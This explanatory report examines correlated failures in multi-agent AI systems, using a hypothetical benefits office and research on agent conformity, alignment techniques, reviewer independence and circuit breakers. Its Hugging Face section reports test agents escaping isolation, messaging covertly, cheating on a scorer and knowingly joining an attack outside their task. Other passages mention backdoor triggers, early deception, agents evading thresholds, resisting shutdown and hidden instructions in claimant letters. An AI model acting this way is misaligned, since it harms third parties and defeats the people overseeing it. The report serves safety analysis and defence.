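AI systems can also fail through their connections while every part seems to work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current and a technician who follows it. They also report experiments in which agents handed work down through layers of other agents. In some of these hierarchies, deeper delegation led agents to exceed their permissions more often, even when they completed more of the work.

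Perrow's comparison fails in two places. A crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air, but an office can often pause its software, restore an earlier version and examine the records. AI networks may therefore leave more room for intervention than his examples did. On the other hand, an AI agent may look for a way round a safeguard, which a valve never does. His argument also applies less to simple limits. The daily cap on stopped payments makes the benefits office easier to predict, whereas a third AI that reviews the second AI's comments on the first makes the office harder to predict.

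### Fifty agents that see one another's answers

A mistaken belief can also spread when no part is defective. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue that whether agents act as people want depends partly on the agents around them, so testing each one alone is not enough. An experiment the following year provided some quantitative evidence for this argument.

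In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Each agent held one of two opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's opinion and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own previous answer. The researchers repeated this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, including a few trivial ones such as cats and dogs.

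Two numbers described almost all of the agents' choices. The first, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The second, h, measures its own leaning towards one opinion. If m is the share of agents supporting that opinion minus the share supporting the other, the chance that an agent chooses it is

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field. It implies that a group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against, if β is above 1 and h is smaller than

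√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27. Agents with a leaning of 0.2 choose their preferred opinion 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 4% of the time when all the others hold the opposite opinion. A group of them can therefore stay for a very long time with about 94% of its members on the opposite side. Agents with a slightly stronger leaning of 0.3 choose their preferred opinion 77% of the time in an evenly divided group, and a group of them escapes from the opposite opinion. The two models would look fairly similar if their agents were tested singly, although only the first risks getting stuck as a group on the opinion its agents don't prefer.

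The risk varied widely between models. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the danger zone for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. One pair of opinions, about gender and biological sex, trapped Gemma but not the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Even Gemma agents always returned to favouring renewable energy, however many of them began on the side of fossil fuels. To check the theory, De Marzo and colleagues tested 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the groups that recovered from those that stayed on that side.

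They then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In one run with Gemma, 35 of them changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough. Larger groups gave no protection, since conformity stayed about the same or grew with size in tests with 20 to 500 agents, while the agents' own leanings weakened. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports a related pattern for conventions, in which the effect of a committed minority became more predictable as the population grew from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 agents.

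Advocates of networks can draw a good reply from the same mathematics. With β at 2 and a leaning of 0.2, De Marzo and colleagues' formula implies that pushing the group to the disfavoured side takes stubborn agents equal to about 40% of its size, while bringing it back takes only about 4%. A few persistent dissenters can therefore correct the rest, but only if someone keeps those dissenters from conforming and most agents lean the right way when free of pressure.

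In this experiment, a "misaligned" group is one that settled on the opposite of what it chose from an even start, which need not be harmful or false. The agents chose between two bare labels, could not offer reasons or look anything up, and had no option to abstain. The Gemini and ChatGPT models also ran with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Five wordings of the instructions all produced conformity, but changing the wording moved some opinion pairs into or out of the danger zone. An agent that can check a payslip may resist a false majority much better. Still, the experiment gives the benefits office a reason besides preventing collusion to hide AI reviewers' verdicts from one another until each has answered.

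### The attack on Hugging Face

Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing agents for hacking ability and meant them to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

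The attack began with a common cause. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, which gave many agents the same reason to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

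The links then turned many separate attempts into one large effort. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. Some specialised in assigning work to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which let it reach milestones that METR thinks similar agents would probably not have reached alone. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started. More than 90% of them quickly joined, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was unethical and outside their task. They explained that joining would help the shared project, and they showed a general inclination to help their peers.

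In the cascade calculation, k was in the hundreds because the board linked each message to hundreds of agents at once, and q was high because most agents that saw the call to attack acted on it. Halving either would have left kq far above 1. Every agent also ran on one of two OpenAI models, so a reason that persuaded one agent was likely to persuade others.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack, and the people and systems that eventually noticed it did so in a roundabout way.

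| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in the same kind of test. Staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, a second alert leads staff to find that agents have taken control of a shared software store. They take it offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumes with some routes closed |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
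| 11 July | Agents gain their first foothold on Hugging Face's machines |
| 12 July | Many agents' runs end at once, and activity falls |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | An alert about other agent activity, inside OpenAI, starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and stops the tests |

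METR does not know why so many runs ended on 12 July, so nobody can credit the drop in activity to a safeguard. Hugging Face's decision to cut off access is the clearest case of a check that worked. It came from a separate organisation with its own records and a strong interest in stopping the intruder.

The harm had spread through one link between the two companies, but they found its cause through another. They discovered their shared problem partly by chance. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer worried about its data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

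Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Someone had noticed the agents' messages, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection, who could have stopped the tests, had not understood their importance when testing resumed.

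Perrow's argument fits part of the incident. OpenAI had set up the shared software store partly so that agents would not need to contact the internet directly, but the agents used it both to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. The incident is a weaker example of many active safeguards failing together, because OpenAI had deliberately switched some of them off. OpenAI's products use a model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. However, this result comes from OpenAI itself, which already knew what to look for.

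METR's evidence has limits too. Its team worked at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it describes these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, though METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

### Recovery by rearranging

Woods works in resilience engineering, which studies how people and machines cope with events nobody planned for. His slides support adaptability more strongly than the Hugging Face incident does. In the 18 aviation cases, crews were central to dealing with faulty automation, mainly by changing which systems were on and what each controlled. They often faced unclear signals, too many alerts and little time. Woods wants designers to show people what each automated agent will do next, and to test whether people and agents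 can still coordinate after a disruption. He also wants systems to adapt before they run out of capacity, because an overloaded team has no capacity left for a new problem.

United Airlines Flight 232 shows how much improvisation can achieve. In July 1989 one of the aircraft's engines burst over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three redundant hydraulic systems. The crew had no procedure for flying without hydraulics. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, with help from a training pilot who happened to be travelling as a passenger. About 45 minutes later they reached the runway at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, but more than 180 of the 296 people on board survived.

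The crew succeeded as far as they did because they could use the engines as another way to control the aircraft, had the skill to do so and had 45 minutes. A benefits office can keep similar reserves, such as caseworkers who still know how to decide a claim by hand and a payment system that does not depend on the AI. Extra links help most when they lead to people or tools that the fault has not affected. A link to another customer of the same supplier, for instance, helps little when that supplier has an outage.

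Adaptability can also serve harmful ends. OpenAI closed some of the agents' routes on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. They shared discoveries, divided the work and recovered from setbacks, as advocates hope a healthy network will. So Softmax's hope for organic alignment, in which agents learn to act as one, depends on what the agents learn to do together.

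### Enough time to repair

Whether a network can correct a fault comes down to a condition on time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until irreversible harm

The three delays add up, so speed in one stage can't make up for a long delay in another. Suppose a wrong refusal takes effect after 14 days. If the office needs six days to notice a pattern, three to decide that it is a fault and four to reopen the files, it finishes with one day to spare. If managers then add a second approval that takes two days, the repair comes a day late and tenants lose their payments, even though the extra approval may prevent some mistaken repairs.

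The delay matters more when a fault is spreading. If the number of wrong files doubles every day, noticing after five days instead of three leaves four times as many to repair, so the repair also takes longer. An office with a fixed number of caseworkers may then miss a deadline it would have met if it had noticed two days earlier.

At Hugging Face, the agents went from a first foothold to broad control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off about two days after that foothold, and OpenAI stopped the tests more than eight days after it. Engineers could replace stolen credentials and rebuild servers, but they couldn't undo the copying of private data. To prevent that, people would have had to notice the intrusion, decide what to do and act within hours. An automatic circuit breaker can shorten the decision, provided that something detects the fault.

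An office can also meet the condition by delaying the harm. If it waits a month instead of two weeks before a refusal takes effect, or keeps paying while a claim is in dispute, the same staff have longer to find and correct a mistake. Such delays cost money when the refusal is right. The harm from an attack on someone else's computers is harder to delay, because the attacker sets the pace.

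## Whether independence can be built and tested

Delaying harm gives an office more time to deal with a shared fault. The office can also try to buy checks that don't share the fault. This is difficult because the checks most likely to differ are often more expensive or less accurate, and because the office can't tell from separate test scores whether two checks fail together.

### Seven techniques and what might defeat them

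AI developers face the same problem when they combine several methods of making a model safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined seven such methods and judged which of seven conditions might cause each one to fail.

Three of the methods are cheap because they fit the way companies already train language models. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ranking method that Chai criticised. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI does the ranking, following principles written by people. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one in the hope that the stronger model will outperform it, which has happened on some tasks but not others.

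The other four depart further from current practice or intervene in a different place. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs. Developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result and repeat the process. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals and take no actions.

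The seven conditions include collusion and early deception, in which a model learns to fake good behaviour before developers have finished training it. A technique may also cost so much that developers do not use it, or stop working when AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. Training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many other areas, which is called "emergent misalignment". Finally, a model may behave well in training but badly in new situations.

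| Can this defeat the technique? | High cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
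| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheap techniques share almost all their weaknesses. The five conditions that can defeat RLHF can also defeat the other two, so a developer who uses all three is still exposed to all five. Dung and Mai cite an experiment that fits this pattern, in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. RLHF, training on good examples and training against attacks together failed to remove the trigger.

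Debate and representation engineering largely complement each other, since bad generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both. Every technique except Scientist AI depends on how training generalises. This one overlap could matter more than all the differences, because if bad generalisation has a 20% chance of occurring and defeats both techniques when it does, the pair fails at least 20% of the time. The two may also be hard to combine. As far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has yet built debate into a highly capable general system.

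The table's entries are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. In the table they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting both would give it four weaknesses instead of two, and it would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest.

### A weaker check can be the better buy

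Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in the same ways as the other techniques. The arithmetic for the benefits office shows why.

Suppose an office uses a drafting AI that gets 5% of claims wrong, and is choosing between two products to check its work. The first misses 10% of errors in its supplier's general tests. But it shares a base model with the drafting AI and misses 60% of that AI's errors, which leaves 3% of claims wrong. The second misses 30% of errors, whichever system made them, and leaves 1.5% wrong. Going by the suppliers' tests, the office would have expected 0.5% from the first product and 1.5% from the second, so it would have bought the first, which actually leaves twice as many claims wrong.

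The weaker product may create more work for caseworkers. If the stronger one wrongly flags 4% of correct drafts and the weaker one 20%, caseworkers carry out 38 needless reviews per 1,000 claims with the first and 190 with the second. With the weaker product, the office prevents 15 more errors but carries out 152 more needless reviews, or about ten for each additional error prevented. Those reviews are worthwhile if the error would evict someone, but probably not if it would underpay her by £5.

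The office could also buy both. If the weaker product misses 30% of the errors that the stronger one lets through, 0.9% of claims stay wrong. A developer can similarly combine methods over time by keeping a different one in reserve. Dung and Mai give the example of a method for training agents that do not resist shutdown. Developers could switch to it if resistance became a serious problem with current methods.

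### Counting sources of evidence instead of reviewers

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to count reviewers that accounts for the evidence they share. The idea comes from data centres, where engineers spread copies of a file over several power supplies because one failed supply stops every machine connected to it. An epistemic fault domain is the set of reviewers that a single upstream fault can affect. A panel's score is the smallest number of faults that could together affect enough reviewers to authorise an action.

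For example, the office might require two of three AI reviewers to agree before it stops a payment. If all three consult the payroll database, the score is 1 even if they run on different models, because one false entry can reach all of them. Suppose instead that one consults the payroll database, another the tenant's bank statements and the third a letter from her employer. The score would be 2 if these sources were independent, but the employer also supplies the payroll data, so one mistake by the employer can reach two reviewers and the score is still 1. In general, He and Yu prove that discovering a shared source can never raise the score. They would treat any dependency that nobody can trace as shared, which seems the right rule for an office whose suppliers won't say which base model they use.

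Hiring a fourth reviewer doesn't help if two approvals are still enough, because any two reviewers who could authorise a mistake before still can. If an action needs m approvals and no single fault reaches more than r reviewers, the score is at least m/r, rounded up, and at most m. The office therefore has to separate the evidence, and it must also require more approvals to get a score above 2.

He and Yu simulated panels of three with one corrupted source of evidence.

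| Panel | Unsafe actions approved, two of three needed | Unsafe actions approved, all three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The simulation by He and Yu used random numbers in place of language models as reviewers. It set the probability that a false record would mislead each reviewer and left out errors that come from the models themselves. The results therefore depend on these assumptions and are not evidence that using different models is useless. Reviewers also disagreed more often when they had separate evidence, in about 91% of the corrupted cases compared with 26% when they shared it. If real systems behave similarly, the office could treat disagreement as a sign that one of its sources was wrong.

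A high score does not mean that a decision is probably right. Reviewers with separate evidence can still make the same mistake on a hard claim, and the software's records of where evidence came from may be incomplete or contain forged entries. Separate evidence, such as bank statements, also takes time to collect, and some tenants will reasonably object to handing it over.

### Guarantees without assuming independence

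The office may still want a probability it can rely on when it doesn't know how its checks depend on each other. Suppose three checks miss 10%, 15% and 20% of errors. If they were independent, 0.3% of errors would get past all three. But any error that gets past all three must get past the best one, so the true figure can't exceed 10%. It would be 10% if the other two also missed everything the best one misses. Without more information, the office can guarantee only that joint failure is no higher than the best check's failure rate, however many worse checks it adds.

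Bhardwaj and colleagues start from the same classical result, stated for success instead of failure, and find it safe but often useless. If four agents each do their part of a job correctly 75% of the time, the result guarantees nothing about how often all four succeed together. To get a stronger guarantee, the researchers measure how often agents succeed together and work out the worst case that fits the measurements.

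Testing checks in pairs cannot establish exactly how often three of them fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors, and tests show that every pair misses 5% together. All three together then miss at most 5%, which happens if every error that gets past two checks also gets past the third, but they might never all miss the same error. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' data on four agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Using only the results for single agents and pairs, they could guarantee that this rate was at least 24.6%. Including groups of three raised that minimum to 41.2%.

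Bhardwaj and colleagues show that filling such gaps with a standard statistical model of how failures cluster can be dangerous. They constructed three components that all succeed together 33.0% of the time, but a common model that matches each component's success rate and each pair's joint success rate gives 39.2%. The model's lower limit should be at or below the true rate, but in simulations with 250 observations this was so in only 36% of runs. With 2,000 observations, the share fell to 1%, because the extra data narrowed the model's range around the wrong number.

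When the office can run all its checks on the same files, it should plant errors in them and count how many get past every check. If at least one check catches each of 299 planted errors, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of errors get past them all. Three independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the actual rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 planted errors, again with none missed by every check. The errors must also be varied, since 299 copies of one mistake amount to little more than a single test.

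Managers may be tempted to stop the test when the results look good, which makes a false assurance more likely. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a rule that allows for this and works like a series of bets. To show that its checks catch more than 80% of planted errors, the office could start with an imaginary £1. Every catch increases the money by 12.5%, and every joint miss halves it. If the checks really catch no more than 80%, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, however often the managers look. Starting from £1, 26 catches in a row would be enough to reach £20.

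### Limits and circuit breakers

Unlike the checks described so far, the daily cap on stopped payments works without interpreting a claim, so it cannot share an AI's misreading of a contract. Its own faults, such as a wrong setting, have little to do with language. Simple limits are therefore among the most independent protections an office can use, although they only contain the damage from errors and do not find them.

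*The AI Safety Paradox*, an opinion piece from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues for such limits. A bank teller can follow every rule and still help a fraudster, so banks also have transaction limits and alarms that do not depend on the teller's judgement. The piece recommends that AI developers likewise rely on quotas, rate limits and network isolation. It warns that developers may leave out these controls when a model politely refuses harmful requests. But the controls can fail, as when OpenAI's agents found ways out of an environment that the company meant to isolate.

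A circuit breaker goes further than a fixed limit because it slows or stops activity when something unusual happens. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes breakers for a future in which general intelligence first appears as a network of specialised agents that trade services. A sudden rise in transactions or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power could trigger them. The response might start with a higher charge for each transaction or a limit on the fastest agents, and could escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

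Choosing a breaker's threshold is difficult. Suppose the office decides 500 claims a day and normally refuses 40 of them, or 8%. A breaker that trips above 60 refusals a day would almost never trip by chance. A fault that raised refusals to 15% would produce about 75 a day and trip it almost at once. But a fault that raised them to 10% would have only about a 6% chance of tripping it each day, and might last for weeks. A second breaker, tripping above 240 refusals in a five-day week, would detect this fault in the first week about three times in four, and would seldom trip by chance. Neither breaker would detect a fault that wrongly refused 20 people a day and wrongly accepted 20 others.

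Agents may also learn to stay below a known threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some triggers to change and remain hidden from the agents. But a tenants' association could not easily check whether a breaker with hidden triggers worked.

Their other proposals use financial incentives. An agent could put up a deposit before taking on a risky task and lose the deposit if it acted maliciously or negligently. Agents that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee, because the repetition makes it harder for others to find what they need. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks also cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more.

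One proposal is to keep a market of AI agents behind a boundary, with monitored channels to the outside world. Complete isolation would be safest, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a fully sealed market useless and accepts that a partly open one always carries some risk of spreading a crisis to the real economy. Human approval at the boundary may not be enough, since agents could send more requests than people can review.

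Tomašev and colleagues combine all these measures in a defence in depth. They say it would be robust if the failures of its parts were largely uncorrelated, which is a large assumption. AI judges would decide whether agents had fulfilled their contracts, and weaker AI systems might monitor stronger ones, but both could share a base model with the agents they were watching. The central registers and controls would also be a tempting target, because anyone who captured them could switch off the protections. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

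### Working without the AI

A breaker helps only if the office can cope after it trips. Suppose the AI fails for five days, and ten caseworkers can each decide 22 claims a day by hand. With 500 claims arriving daily, 280 go undecided each day, leaving a backlog of 1,400. If the restored system can handle 600 claims a day, the office needs another 14 working days to catch up. The office should therefore decide in advance which claims come first, such as those of tenants who are about to lose their homes.

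Stopping the AI may also be difficult because an agent may have passed work to other agents, which carry on after the first one stops. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to track all such delegated work and to have a safe procedure for resuming it if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. A rehearsal is the only convincing test of whether an office can do this. Managers could switch the AI off for a day without warning the caseworkers, then count the claims decided by hand and look for tasks that kept running. A rehearsal will delay some decisions, so the office should keep paying existing claimants throughout.

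In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers studied "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with very few errors. In *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applies to AI five practices that Karl Weick and colleagues identified in these organisations in 1999. The organisations study every near miss, and take a lack of near misses as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They hire people with different kinds of training to get several explanations of the same event. A small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing. Teams practise improvising responses to surprises, and anyone can stop operations.

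According to Dietterich, the US Navy adopted many of these practices after the cruiser *Vincennes*, which had a highly automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The practices seem sensible for a benefits office too, but the evidence for them is limited. Researchers chose the organisations because they had few errors, so the studies cannot show how many others used the same practices and still had accidents.

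Dietterich would let AI systems stop operations as well. This could be useful, though false alarms would add up. If 20 people and AI systems can each stop the office, and each does so needlessly on 1% of days, independently of the others, the office stops on about 18% of days. False alarms would be much less disruptive if they triggered a smaller step, such as pausing one type of decision.

He also argues that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot deal with its mistakes. In 15 trials of face recognition, the South Wales police identified 234 people wanted on warrants but had 2,451 false alarms. Staff in an office could check every alarm, but an officer facing someone who may be armed could not.

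### Rules on relying on the same suppliers

A regulator can find out how many offices depend on the same supplier, but a single office cannot. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. Before signing a contract that supports a critical function, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether they already depend heavily on it or on companies closely connected with it. They also need a plan for leaving the supplier. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector and oversee it directly.

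DORA does not limit how many banks can use one supplier, so the whole sector can still depend on one large cloud company. The rules do make supervisors aware of the dependence and give them some power over the supplier. The rules are better suited to outages than to shared errors of judgement. Two AI companies with no business connection may have trained their models on the same data, but a register of contracts would show them as separate.

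These rules don't cover the benefits office, but it could copy the register. It would need to add the base model behind each product, the source of each piece of evidence and the test cases used to approve each system. The city could then compare all its offices' registers and find, for example, that 12 offices had named the same product as their emergency replacement.

### What a test would have to do

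To test independence, someone has to introduce a fault deliberately and see how far it gets. Waiting for real errors is slow, and the office would never learn about the ones that every check missed. The tests should use copies of files, so that no tenant loses money.

| Fault to introduce | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A false entry in one source of evidence, with the others left correct | How often the panel still stops the payment |
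| A varied set of wrong drafts, including real mistakes by the drafting AI | How many get past every check |
| A hidden instruction in a claimant's letter | Whether the AI systems obey it on the same files |
| A supplier's service withdrawn without warning | Time to switch over, claims decided by hand, tasks still running |
| No fault | Needless objections and stoppages |

He and Yu have written a test of the first kind, with 120 decisions about computer systems and company policy. In one, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. The first source falsely shows that nobody is using the copy, while two others show that people are. Each correct source contains enough information for the right answer, so a panel with separate evidence gains no advantage from knowing more. The test compares the same four panels as the simulation, but with real language models, and would show whether different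 models are any better at spotting a false record. He and Yu have published the tasks and the procedure but no results from real models.

An experiment also needs a control. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one agent in a group of three, they left the other two unchanged and measured how often those two failed together. That rate did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons, which is good evidence that the replacement, rather than some other difference between the runs, caused the changes they found elsewhere.

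The choice of statistic also matters, because a buyer could easily mistake a bad check for an independent one. One replacement in their experiments was a weaker model from the same company. It made many more errors of its own, so a smaller proportion of all failures were joint failures, and it looked more independent than a model from another company. A measure that allows for different error rates showed no significant difference between the two. The office should therefore record how often both checks miss an error, as well as how strongly their misses are linked.

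Besides taking staff time, these tests can add a new single point of failure. The software that He and Yu propose, which traces the evidence behind each decision and blocks any action whose panel scores too low, would be one. It would itself need to be tested with planted faults, such as a forged record of where evidence came from.

No test can cover faults that nobody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Results also go out of date. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their guarantees to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested. If the drafting AI's supplier updates the model every month, the office has to repeat the joint tests every month, or keep using the old version until it has done so.
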